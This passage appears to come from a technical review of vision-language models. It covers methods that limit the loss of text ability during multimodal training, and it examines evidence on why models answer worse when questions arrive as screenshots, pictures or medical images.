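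*MLAN* (2024) applies the idea to instruction tuning, using mainly text instructions. The experiments hold the total at 186,000 examples, so each additional text example replaces one with an image. *MLAN* reports strong results on both language and vision tests, and argues that text instructions provide knowledge that the model then uses on images. If so, adding text does more than preserve old abilities. But the experiments use a single architecture. Developers also often have hundreds of thousands or millions of instruction examples, so they would have to choose between text and image examples less often.

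### Weighting long and short answers

Even with a fixed mixture, developers must decide how much each example counts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a change from a per-sample loss to a "square-root-normalized per-token loss". We can write the whole family of such losses as

L = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ / Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / nᵢᵃ

where ℓᵢₜ is the loss on token t of example i, and nᵢ is the number of tokens in that example that the model must predict. With a = 1, every example counts equally, which is the per-sample loss. With a = 0, every token counts equally. The square-root version sets a = ½, so an example's total influence is proportional to √n.

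Under the per-sample loss, a typed question with a 400-token answer and an image question with a 4-token answer have equal influence. If every token counted equally, the long answer would have 100 times as much influence. With square-root weighting it has 10 times as much, since √400 / √4 = 10. Compared with the per-sample loss, square-root weighting shifts influence towards long answers, which helps preserve text ability if text examples tend to be longer. Detailed image descriptions would also gain influence.

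The method needs almost no extra computation, but short answers, such as the name of an object, count for less than before. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says the method improved multimodal performance without harming text performance. Qwen3-VL also differs from its predecessor in architecture and data, so its final scores don't show how much the weighting contributed.

### Separate parts for text and images

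Another approach gives images and text different parts of the network. In Wings (2024), Zhang, Lu and colleagues added small visual and textual learners alongside the backbone's attention layers, with a router to blend their outputs. They wanted to stop image tokens from drawing the model's attention away from the text. The added learners make the model somewhat larger and slower.

Many newer models already contain parts that could be divided between images and text. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) reserved some experts for images and the rest for text. Compared with a VLM whose router could send any token to any expert, this strict separation lowered scores on text tests by 22.2% on average and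 on image tests by 4.4%, both in relative terms.

Strict separation probably hurt text scores because the backbone had learned to use all its experts for text and then lost some of them. With DeepSeekMoE as the backbone, text scores fell by 26.2% when text kept 32 of the 64 experts, and by 14.5% when it kept 48. Bo and colleagues got better results with a training objective that only encourages groups of experts to specialise. On average, it raised text scores by 4.2% and image scores by 0.9% over an ordinary VLM, but without a comparison to the original backbone, we don't know how much of its ability this recovered.

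### Penalising departures from the original model

Developers can also penalise the model when its predictions move away from those of the original. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p gives the new model's probabilities for the next token and q the original model's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next token w. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Averaging it over the T positions in a sample of text and adding it to the training loss gives

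loss = new-task loss + λ × (1/T) Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, tested such a penalty on Janus-Pro-7B, which can both read and generate images. They trained one LoRA adapter on Welsh text, then on generating anime-style pictures, then on medical abstracts. They measured text ability by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

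| Model | Perplexity on general English | Perplexity on Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.71 | 40.7 |
| After Welsh | 12.16 | 9.56 |
| After anime, without text penalty | 229.8 | 4,634 |
| After anime, with text penalty | 13.53 | 168.8 |
| After anime without the penalty, then medicine | 12.14 | 40.80 |

After image training without the penalty, the model answered an English prompt with only whitespace. Its MMLU score fell only from 47.7% to 47.2%, because that test doesn't require writing. Choi and colleagues found a milder version of this gap between writing ability and test scores in ordinary VLMs. Training on medical abstracts then restored general English, so the image training had blocked that ability without erasing it. Welsh returned only to its original level, so the model had lost the Welsh it had learned in the first run.

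The penalty prevented the damage to general English, and the model learned the anime style about equally well. The penalty also requires no second copy of the model, since switching off the adapter restores the original. However, it can preserve only abilities the original model already had. Welsh perplexity still ended four times worse than that of a model with no Welsh training.

This was a much harsher test than learning to read images. A model learning to generate images gets no training signal for its text output unless the developers add one, whereas a VLM learning to read images is trained to write text throughout. That may be why Li and colleagues could train on five fields in sequence without a collapse. Lowering the learning rate also helped less here. At one fifth of the rate, Welsh perplexity still rose to 669, and the model learned the anime style less well. But when Colasurdo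 and colleagues ran the image training directly on the original model, English perplexity barely changed, from 13.71 to 13.78, so the damage depended on the order of training.

### The Qwen3-Omni pretraining study

The remedies so far all start from a finished language model. The Qwen Team also tested whether mixing other kinds of data into pretraining from an early stage avoids the loss altogether. It pretrained three models, each with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. One was a text-only baseline and another a vision baseline. The third, the Omni model, received the same text and visual data as the baselines, plus audio and audio-visual data. The team matched learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and the number of passes over each kind of data.

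These are the results on text for the base models, before any post-training:

| Test | Text-only | Omni | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.24 | 81.69 | −0.45 |
| MMLU-Redux | 80.17 | 80.60 | −0.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.81 | 61.57 | 0.24 |
| SuperGPQA | 38.24 | 40.14 | −1.90 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 83.79 | 83.53 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 90.83 | 91.36 | −0.53 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 60.84 | 60.42 | 0.42 |
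| EvalPlus (coding) | 69.70 | 73.96 | −4.26 |
| MultiPL-E (coding) | 65.75 | 64.79 | 0.96 |
| MBPP (coding) | 72.60 | 72.60 | 0.00 |
| CRUX-O (predicting a program's output) | 66.94 | 69.06 | −2.12 |
| MGSM (multilingual maths) | 78.75 | 79.93 | −1.18 |
| INCLUDE (multilingual knowledge) | 65.17 | 64.73 | 0.44 |

The Omni model leads on seven tests, ties on one and trails by less than a point on five. On the three largest knowledge tests, it is slightly ahead on MMLU, slightly behind on MMLU-Pro and nearly two points ahead on SuperGPQA. The Qwen Team nevertheless reports no measurable gain in language ability from images or audio, which is a sensible reading of such small differences. Text did improve performance on images and audio, and the Omni model beat the vision baseline on 9 of 12 image and video tests, including MMMU (59.33 to 57.22).

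Wu and colleagues likewise found no overall text loss when they trained smaller models from scratch. The Qwen3-Omni study extends that result to a much larger model and to specialist tests on which that model scores well above chance. But the study's table gives no text scores for the vision baseline, so we can't separate the effect of images from that of audio. Limited resources also kept the experiment to one model size. Finally, the table lists the training compute as exactly matched, which is hard to reconcile with the Omni model's extra data unless compute was matched separately for each kind of data.

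### What changes by the time of release

The released Qwen3-Omni models do trail their text-only counterparts. The Qwen Team compares the 30B-A3B versions with the text-only Qwen3 models from the 2507 release:

| Test | Instruct: text-only | Instruct: Omni | Text loss | Thinking: text-only | Thinking: Omni | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 89.3 | 86.6 | 2.7 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 2.6 |
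| GPQA | 70.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 | 73.4 | 73.1 | 0.3 |
| AIME25 | 61.3 | 65.0 | −3.7 | 85.0 | 73.7 | 11.3 |
| IFEval | 84.7 | 81.0 | 3.7 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 3.8 |
| BFCL-v3 (using software tools) | 65.1 | 64.4 | 0.7 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 9.2 |
| PolyMATH (multilingual maths) | 43.1 | 37.9 | 5.2 | 52.6 | 47.1 | 5.5 |

The Omni model trails in 21 of the 23 text-test comparisons in the report. The Qwen Team describes its text abilities as on par with those of the text-only models, which is fair for GPQA but generous for most of the other tests.

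On MMLU-Redux, the multimodal base model leads its text-only counterpart by 0.4 points, but the multimodal Instruct model trails by 2.7. Post-training is the most likely cause, since it comes between the two measurements. It included fine-tuning on text, image and audio conversations, distillation from larger text models, and reinforcement learning on several kinds of input. The loss of nearly four points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, also resembles what Shiono and colleagues found after visual instruction tuning.

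But the text-only models had their own post-training, which may simply have been better. The AIME25 results offer some support for this, because the Omni model leads in the Instruct version but trails in the Thinking version, as Qwen3-VL did. The released Omni model also started from the weights of a finished Qwen3 language model, so its pretraining may have differed from that in the controlled study. To test whether multimodal post-training causes the gap, the developers could give the text-only and Omni base models identical text post-training, then repeat the Omni model's post-training with images and audio included. If the Omni model fell behind only in the second case, the multimodal part of post-training would be the cause.

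## Does a model answer worse when the same question is shown as a picture?

Models usually answer worse when a question is shown as a picture, but the size of the loss varies widely. On specialist questions shown in clear type, the strongest recent models come within about two points of their scores on the same questions as text, while several smaller models lose between 4 and 9 points. Replacing a word with a photograph of the thing it names lowers scores more, even for strong models. The popular explanation that models reason less when a question is an image fits arithmetic well but knowledge questions poorly.

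### Screenshots of exam questions

Sun and colleagues gave seven VLMs the same questions in five forms. Three are the typed question, a screenshot of it, and the screenshot with typed instructions for answering. In the other two, the model transcribes the screenshot before answering, either within one response or as a separate step. The table gives accuracy on the typed questions and the screenshots, with the format gap (typed minus screenshot) in points.

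| Model | MMLU: typed | MMLU: screenshot | Format gap | GPQA: typed | GPQA: screenshot | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.33 | 90.93 | 1.40 | 81.25 | 80.13 | 1.12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.97 | 80.74 | 2.23 | 42.63 | 34.60 | 8.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.44 | 71.01 | 7.43 | 43.75 | 35.04 | 8.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.34 | 73.79 | 4.55 | 42.41 | 43.97 | −1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.80 | 67.36 | 0.44 | 34.15 | 30.58 | 3.57 |
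| InternVL3-8B | 59.83 | 33.93 | 25.90 | 33.71 | 32.81 | 0.90 |
| Pixtral-12B | 37.89 | 42.76 | −4.87 | 31.25 | 27.23 | 4.02 |

On each test, six of the seven models do worse when the questions are shown as screenshots. But GPQA has only 448 questions, so GPT-5.2's loss there is five questions, and only the drops for InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B are statistically significant.

The results are different on the arithmetic test GSM8K. Qwen3-VL-8B falls from 93.6% to 30.7% and InternVL3-8B from 78.0% to 42.5%, but none of the other five models loses more than 0.2 points. Small changes to the prompt can also have a large effect. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 94.9% when the screenshot contains the whole prompt, but 4.5% when the instructions about how to answer are typed instead. Since it can clearly read and solve the problems, the drop must have another cause, perhaps the form of its answers.

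Some of the typed scores are implausibly low. Pixtral-12B gets 3.8% on typed GSM8K problems, but 75.9% when the prompt tells it to transcribe the screenshot and then solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 19.5% on the typed problems, but *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.4% for it on GSM-Symbolic, a close relative of GSM8K, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step solutions. InternVL3-8B's typed MMLU score rises from 59.8% to 75.2% after training on arithmetic solutions, which are very unlikely to have taught it law and medicine. The prompts are the most likely cause. They ask for the final answer inside a pair of tags, and the typed MMLU prompt also says to respond with just the letter. The screenshot omits the letter-only instruction, so the two versions differ slightly. Pixtral's negative gap on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that it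 answers better from pictures, and InternVL3-8B's 25.9-point gap is very hard to interpret.

### The case for shortened reasoning

Sun and colleagues attribute the format gap mainly to models reasoning less when the question is an image. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B writes an average of 617 characters in response to a typed problem and 32 in response to a screenshot. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after covering the first 6 miles in two hours. The model solves the typed version correctly by working out that one hour remains for the last 6 miles, which gives 6, but it responds to the screenshot with only the number 12.

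Adding the words "Please think step-by-step" to the image raises the model's score from 30.7% to 87.0% without any further training. This is strong evidence that the model could already read the problems but was answering without working through them.

The researchers also tried to fix the habit permanently with self-distillation, training the model on its own outputs. They collected the model's solutions to typed questions, kept those with correct final answers, and paired each with a screenshot of the same question. They then trained small LoRA matrices in the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. Training on about 7,000 GSM8K examples took two hours on one processor and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's screenshot score to 92.7%, almost level with its typed score of 94.1%. In a version of the experiment that also trained the encoder, keeping the solutions with wrong answers hardly hurt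 the results, so the model seems mostly to have learned to write out its working.

### Does it explain knowledge questions?

The results of the same training are much less encouraging on MMLU. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy and its average answer length in words.

| Version of the model | Typed: accuracy | Typed: words | Screenshot: accuracy | Screenshot: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.44 | 38.7 | 71.01 | 7.7 |
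| After self-distillation on GSM8K | 75.49 | 7.9 | 72.70 | 40.2 |
| After self-distillation on MMLU | 72.20 | 262.1 | 71.73 | 258.1 |

Self-distillation on MMLU cut the gap between typed and screenshot scores from 7.43 points to 0.47, but about nine tenths of that reduction came from a 6.24-point fall in the typed score. The screenshot score rose by only 0.72 points, though the model's answers to screenshots became 33 times as long.

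Results from the version trained on GSM8K also suggest that short answers aren't the main problem. Its answers to typed questions shrank to about 8 words, roughly the length of the original model's answers to screenshots, but it still scored 4.5 points higher on typed questions than the original did on screenshots. Its own answers to screenshots were five times as long as its answers to typed questions, yet less accurate.

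The explanation could still hold if training damaged the model's knowledge while restoring its reasoning, and the two effects cancelled out on screenshots. The drop in the typed score makes some damage likely. Adding the step-by-step instruction to the MMLU screenshots without any training would test this, but Sun and colleagues ran that experiment only on GSM8K.

Van Sprang and colleagues come close to it. They asked 15 models for step-by-step answers in every format, and counted only questions whose text the model had transcribed perfectly. They also left out long questions and any containing mathematical markup. These are some of their MMLU results:

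| Model | Typed | Screenshot | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.6 | 72.2 | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 82.9 | 83.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3 | 83.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6 | 72.9 | −0.3 |

Three of these models lose at least 5 points even though they could transcribe every question and were told to reason step by step in both formats. Reduced reasoning could still contribute, since asking for steps doesn't guarantee answers of equal length, but a missing instruction can't be the cause. The three models at the bottom have no gap, which suggests that training can remove it.

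InternVL3-8B does the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Sun and colleagues found that its answers averaged 5 words on typed MMLU questions and 122 on screenshots, often because it copied out the question first, yet its accuracy was still 26 points lower on the screenshots.

Their analysis of 5,245 wrong answers also doesn't settle whether image input leaves the model's knowledge intact. They conclude that it does, because factual mistakes made up almost the same share of errors on typed questions and images, while calculation mistakes rose from 11.1% to 16.7%. But the model makes more errors on images, so a constant share means more factual errors. Qwen3-VL-8B gets about 22 of every 100 typed MMLU questions wrong and 29 of every 100 screenshots. If half the errors are factual in both cases, factual errors rise from 11 to between 14 and 15. The increase in calculation mistakes is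 also no longer significant when the comparison is made within the same model and test. Human annotators agreed only moderately with GPT-5.2, which did much of the sorting, and the most difficult distinction was between errors of fact and errors of reasoning.

### Size and style of type

The text in the picture may simply be hard to read. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU questions shown as images with text of different sizes. The model scored 76.0% on typed questions and 68.5% on images set in 16-point Arial, a gap of 7.5 points that closely matches the one Sun and colleagues found for the same model. It scored 74.3% in 48-point Arial and 75.3% in 32-point Times New Roman, so larger text removed most of the gap. The standard prompt for the images asked for a single letter as the answer, which left little room for written reasoning at any text size.

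Small type may therefore also explain some of the MMLU gap in Sun and colleagues' study. We can't be sure, because they drew their images differently, and halving the resolution hardly affected most models' scores on the science test ARC.

Bigger models can still lose accuracy when questions are shown as images. Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 82.9% on typed MMLU questions to 78.6% on images in Arial and 72.3% on images in Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. The much larger and newer Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 90.1% on typed questions and between 90.1% and 91.1% on images with text from 9 to 48 points.

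Liu and colleagues also measured how much optical character recognition (OCR) helps when it converts the image into typed text before the VLM answers. On the MMLU questions in their benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.4% from the original text, 58.2% from images and 65.8% from text extracted by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. InternVL3.5-8B scored 71.2%, 57.6% and 68.8%, respectively. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 therefore recovered about three quarters of the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B and about four fifths for InternVL3.5-8B. Tesseract, an older OCR program, made so many mistakes that both models did far better reading the images themselves.

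After OCR, the model receives typed text, so the remaining loss of about two and a half points must come from errors in the extracted text, lost formatting or chance. It doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that models treat text in pixels differently from typed text, beyond any trouble with reading it. The points recovered with OCR are a little ambiguous too, since typed input removes both reading errors and any tendency to reason less about images.

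Sun and colleagues had each model transcribe the screenshot and then answer its own transcript as a new typed question. Qwen3-VL-8B's score recovered fully on GSM8K, to 94.8%, but on MMLU it reached only 73.6%, less than halfway back to its typed score. The second step involves no image, so shortened reasoning about images can't explain the shortfall. Either the transcripts contained mistakes or they differed from the original prompt in some other way. But the procedure also causes new failures. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of GSM8K problems directly from screenshots and 68.2% after transcribing them, so an inability to read the screenshots can't explain the drop.

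Their other evidence against reading errors is a very weak correlation (r = 0.163) between the proportion of words a model misread and its accuracy. But the calculation pools different models and tests, so differences in model ability and test difficulty could hide a real effect of misreading. A better check compared individual questions in a handwriting font and found no significant link between misread words and wrong answers. However, it covered only 50 questions for each combination of model and test, and a single misread symbol can ruin a question while barely changing the proportion of misread words.

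Studies disagree about how much the font matters. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could move accuracy by as much as 38 points, with handwriting lowering it the most. Van Sprang and colleagues found differences of no more than two points for most models, even with a cursive font. Sun and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed the effect because it measured whether answers were consistent, but that study also compared accuracy. The choice and size of font seem a more likely reason. In Liu and colleagues' tests on MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 4 points lower with Brush Script than with Arial at font size 16, but only 0.3 points lower at size 32 or 48. Van Sprang and colleagues also found that most models did better with coloured text than with black, especially red or yellow, for no obvious reason.

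### Why GPT-5.2 drops 11.7 points on VISTA-Bench

VISTA-Bench has 1,500 questions from four existing tests. A third are MMLU questions with no picture. The rest come with a picture, which stays the same while the wording changes from typed text to an image. This subset includes 400 knowledge questions, in fields such as medicine, engineering and economics. These are the results on the two sets of knowledge questions:

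| Model | No picture: typed | No picture: as image | With picture: typed | With picture: wording as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 78.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 46.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 71.8 | 70.4 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 69.2 | 28.6 | 41.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4 | 58.2 | 48.5 | 37.8 |

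Model size is a poor predictor of the drop. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with 7 billion parameters, loses almost nothing, while GPT-5.2 loses about 13 points on both sets and 11.7 points over the whole benchmark (69.5% to 57.8%). But when Sun and colleagues showed MMLU questions as screenshots, GPT-5.2 lost only 1.4 points.

The text in VISTA-Bench is often hard to read. Liu and colleagues set 562 of the 1,500 questions in 9-point type and 479 in Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting; 57% of the questions have one or both. Every image is 800 pixels wide and one point equals one pixel, so 9-point letters are less than nine pixels tall. Legibility clearly affects other models on this benchmark. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking has an overall gap of 3.1 points, which grows to 7.7 in 9-point type and 9.2 in Brush Script and almost disappears in large, ordinary type.

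GPT-5.2's losses are also spread widely. It loses 10 points on questions about perception, such as naming the style of a painting, and 10 on visual reasoning. In three of the four categories, it loses 15 or 16 percent of its correct answers when the questions are shown as images. That looks more like trouble reading a certain fraction of the questions than trouble recalling facts.

Small type can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.6 points on the same images. GPT-5.2 may have been running with little or no reasoning. It scored 83.2% on the typed MMLU questions, compared with 92.3% on the full MMLU in Sun and colleagues' test, although VISTA-Bench uses its own selection of questions. Liu and colleagues don't report a reasoning setting for GPT-5.2, and their prompts ask for only a letter. They also count refusals and failed requests as wrong answers, which would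 lower the image score if image requests failed more often than typed ones. Testing GPT-5.2 with 9-point and 48-point type, with reasoning on and off, would distinguish between most of these possibilities.

### Pages from real documents

Sun and colleagues also tested real documents, because models see many more scanned pages and web pages in training than black letters on a blank canvas. On QASPER, which asks about research papers, most models did much better from images of the pages than from the typed text. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.3% to 70.8%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the models' familiarity with real pages.

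A result in their appendix makes this doubtful. When they turned the typed text of the papers into plain images, GPT-5.2 still scored 70.9%. Most of its gain therefore did not come from real page layouts, and something about the typed version probably lowered its score.

On the reading test SQuAD, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0% with typed passages and 84.5% with Wikipedia screenshots, but Wikipedia's wording can differ from the test's passages. When the original passages were shown as images, the model scored 95.5%. This result shows that the effect of a change in content can easily be mistaken for an effect of format. Both tests supply the answer in the document, so they measure reading more than specialist knowledge.

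### Equal scores from different answers

A model can have a format gap of zero and still get different questions right in each format. Suppose it gets 75 of 100 questions right when they are typed and 75 right when they are shown as screenshots, but only 60 of those are the same questions. The gap is zero, but the model got 30 questions right in only one of the two formats.

Van Sprang and colleagues presented each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of both, and calculated how often a model gave the same answer all three times. Averaged over four tests, this rate ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer only 64.6% of the time, even though it scores almost the same on MMLU whether the questions are typed or shown as screenshots.

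Two of the four tests involve calculation, where one slip changes the answer, so consistency on knowledge questions alone may well be higher. Rewording a typed question would probably also change some answers, and the measure doesn't separate this from an effect of images. Still, a hospital that switched from typed notes to scans could get different answers about particular patients even if average accuracy stayed the same.

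### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces some words in MMLU questions with pictures of what the words mean, whereas the tests described so far used pictures of text. A question about playing cards, for example, might show pictures of cards and aces and leave the rest of the sentence as text. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. Its results combine the format gap with something closer to the recall gap, because a model has to recognise what each picture shows.

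All 42 models tested did worse when the same question was shown as a picture. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, and averaged 19.6. GPT-5.2's score fell from 97.2% to 88.7%.

The pictures also make the input much longer, which might distract a model. To check this, Hua and colleagues restored the original words and added blank white images before the question, matching the pictures in number and size. All nine models in this control scored within a point of their text-only result. In another control, they replaced each word with an image of that word. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% with ordinary text, 97.6% with images of words and 90.3% with pictures of things, so nearly all of its loss came from the pictures of things. Six of the other eight models showed a similar pattern. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-1B, more than nine tenths of the loss was already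 present with images of words.

These gaps aren't estimates for MMLU as a whole, because Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in text, got wrong with the chosen words deleted, and got right again with captions in place of the pictures. This makes the questions easier than average and ensures that the replaced words matter. Rebuilding the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filter kept nine models in the same order but raised Gemini 3 Flash's gap from 4.2 to 7.7 points.

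The pictures aren't always clear, either. Two people picked the intended concept from four options 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If their mistakes were spread evenly, about 36% of questions with an average of 4.6 pictures would contain at least one that a person might misidentify. The true figure is probably lower, since the mistakes were concentrated in subjects such as virology and chemistry and the captions had already filtered out many bad pictures. Even so, unclear pictures could account for a fair part of a gap as small as 4 or 5 points.

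The gaps were generally larger in history, law and medicine than in mathematics and physics. Hua and colleagues suggest this is because a maths problem depends mainly on its numbers, which usually stay as text. For example, a model that only has to add up the weights of the books on a shelf has little need to recognise the books.

Models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. This isn't clear evidence that models reason too little about images, because asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't reliably help. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about the same amount for the 8B version. The separately trained Thinking versions of these models had much smaller gaps (10.9 points instead of 18.4, and 12.0 instead of 21.1), so their training seems to help in a way that a prompt doesn't reproduce.

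Hua and colleagues then used the same substitution to create training data. When they trained InternVL3-8B on it, accuracy with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while accuracy on text stayed about the same (74.1% and 74.8%). Unlike the self-distillation of Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU, this training narrowed the gap by raising the lower score.

### Diagrams and notation

Experts in some fields can write the same information as a string of symbols or as a diagram. A chemist can type ethanol as "CCO" in a notation called SMILES, or draw its structure. In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used such pairs from chemistry, chess, music and graph theory (the study of networks of points and lines). They wrote 3,200 four-option questions that a model can answer from either version, and asked 21 models to reason step by step.

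GPT-5 scored 80.4% from text and 63.2% from images overall, but the difference depended heavily on the field:

| Field | GPT-5: text | GPT-5: image | Claude Opus 4.1: text | Claude Opus 4.1: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Graph theory | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |

GPT-5's lower music scores with images more likely come from trouble reading the notes than from knowing less music theory. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem in graph theory, where models invented or confused connections, particularly where lines crossed near the edge of one of the squares the encoder cuts the image into. Changing the resolution, removing colour or turning the images upside down changed scores by about 3 points at most, so the gaps don't depend on one particular way of drawing the images.

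GPT-5 also gave the same answer to both versions only 62.7% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance. If a model answers the text version correctly with probability p and the image version with probability q, independently, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, then

chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p)(1 − q) / 3

For GPT-5 this is 0.804 × 0.632 + 0.196 × 0.368 / 3, or about 53%. Its actual agreement is only ten percentage points higher, so success on one version of a question only weakly predicts success on the other.

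In chemistry, 19 of the 21 models scored higher with the SMILES string than with the diagram. The exceptions were two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (29.6% from text and 44.3% from diagrams) and InternVL2.5-8B (21.9% and 32.8%). Their text scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they could barely use the strings. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way models split text into tokens, which can cut a SMILES string into fragments with no chemical meaning. They tested the same idea in chess by splitting the notation more sensibly for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but its score went from 54.2% to 54.0%. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because the model had learned the notation with the original splits. Alternatively, small models may have seen too little SMILES in training.

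## When specialist questions come with images, does seeing fail or knowing?

When researchers sort models' wrong answers to image questions by cause, they find that most involve misreading the image. But reading a specialist image also takes knowledge, so these mistakes could come from poor vision or missing knowledge. In a large study of school chemistry and biology, most wrong answers stayed wrong even after experts had labelled the images. Images still cause some of the errors. On medical exams, models score lower on questions with images than on text-only questions, while doctors and medical students do about equally well on both.

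### Medical exams and human scores

*Exploring ChatGPT’s Efficacy in Orthopaedic Arthroplasty Questions Compared to Adult Reconstruction Surgeons* (Nieves-Lopez, Wing and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with a surgeon on a specialist fellowship and a senior surgeon with 20 years in practice, using 299 practice questions on hip and knee surgery. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are out of date, but the study includes a human comparison that many studies of newer models lack.

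| | Text-only (131 questions) | With image (168 questions) | Question-set gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 11.4 |
| Fellow | 81.7 | 86.3 | −4.6 |
| Senior surgeon | 84.7 | 85.7 | −1.0 |

The model's 11.4-point gap could simply mean that the image questions are harder. If so, the surgeons should also have done worse on them, and they didn't. Subtracting the fellow's gap from the model's removes whatever difficulty they share:

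(73.3 − 61.9) − (81.7 − 86.3) = 11.4 − (−4.6) = 16.0

Using the senior surgeon as the comparison gives 12.4 points. Both figures assume that a question's difficulty affects people and models alike, which is only roughly true because surgeons look at X-rays every day. The sample is also small, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 16.0-point figure runs from under 3 to nearly 30.

The paper reports no significant difference between ChatGPT-4's overall score (66.9%) and the fellow's (84.3%), but its test measures whether the two tended to get the same questions right, not whether one scored higher. The fellow correctly answered 78 questions that ChatGPT-4 got wrong, while ChatGPT-4 correctly answered 26 that the fellow got wrong. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would almost never arise by chance.

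*The Performance of ChatGPT-4V in Interpreting Images and Tables* (Takagi, Koda and Watari, 2024) used a larger human sample, the people who sat the Japanese medical licensing exam. On text-only questions, GPT-4V (the first version of GPT-4 to accept images) scored 84.5% and the examinees averaged 84.9%. On questions with images, GPT-4V scored 71.9% and the examinees averaged 85.0%. Relative to the examinees, GPT-4V therefore did 12.7 points worse on questions with images than on text-only ones.

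GPT-4V did far worse on questions with tables or figures, scoring 35.0% against the examinees' 83.9%. It got seven of only 20 such questions right, so its true rate is very uncertain. Still, a table is mostly text, and reading one doesn't take the skill needed to read an X-ray. Takagi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V had trouble recognising Japanese characters in images, which would make this more like the screenshot problem than a medical one.

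Newer models have much smaller gaps on the same exam. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams. The last column divides each model's error rate on questions with images by its error rate on questions without them.

| Model | Text-only | With image | Question-set gap | Ratio of error rates |
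|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | 96.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Grok-4 | 97.1 | 91.1 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

For GPT-4V the ratio was 1.8. So the gap in points has shrunk because these models make few mistakes of any kind, while the handicap from images relative to text is about as large as before or larger. Memorised answers probably don't explain the high scores, because the models did about as well on the 2025 exam paper, whose questions and answers the Japanese health ministry released after all four models' training data ended.

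A doctor and a medical student reviewed the mistakes and found that when models misdiagnosed an X-ray or CT scan, they had usually confused left and right. Radiologists display these images as if facing the patient, so the patient's left lung appears on the right side of the image. A model could perceive the image correctly and still fail to apply this convention, and it is hard to say whether that is a failure of perception or of knowledge.

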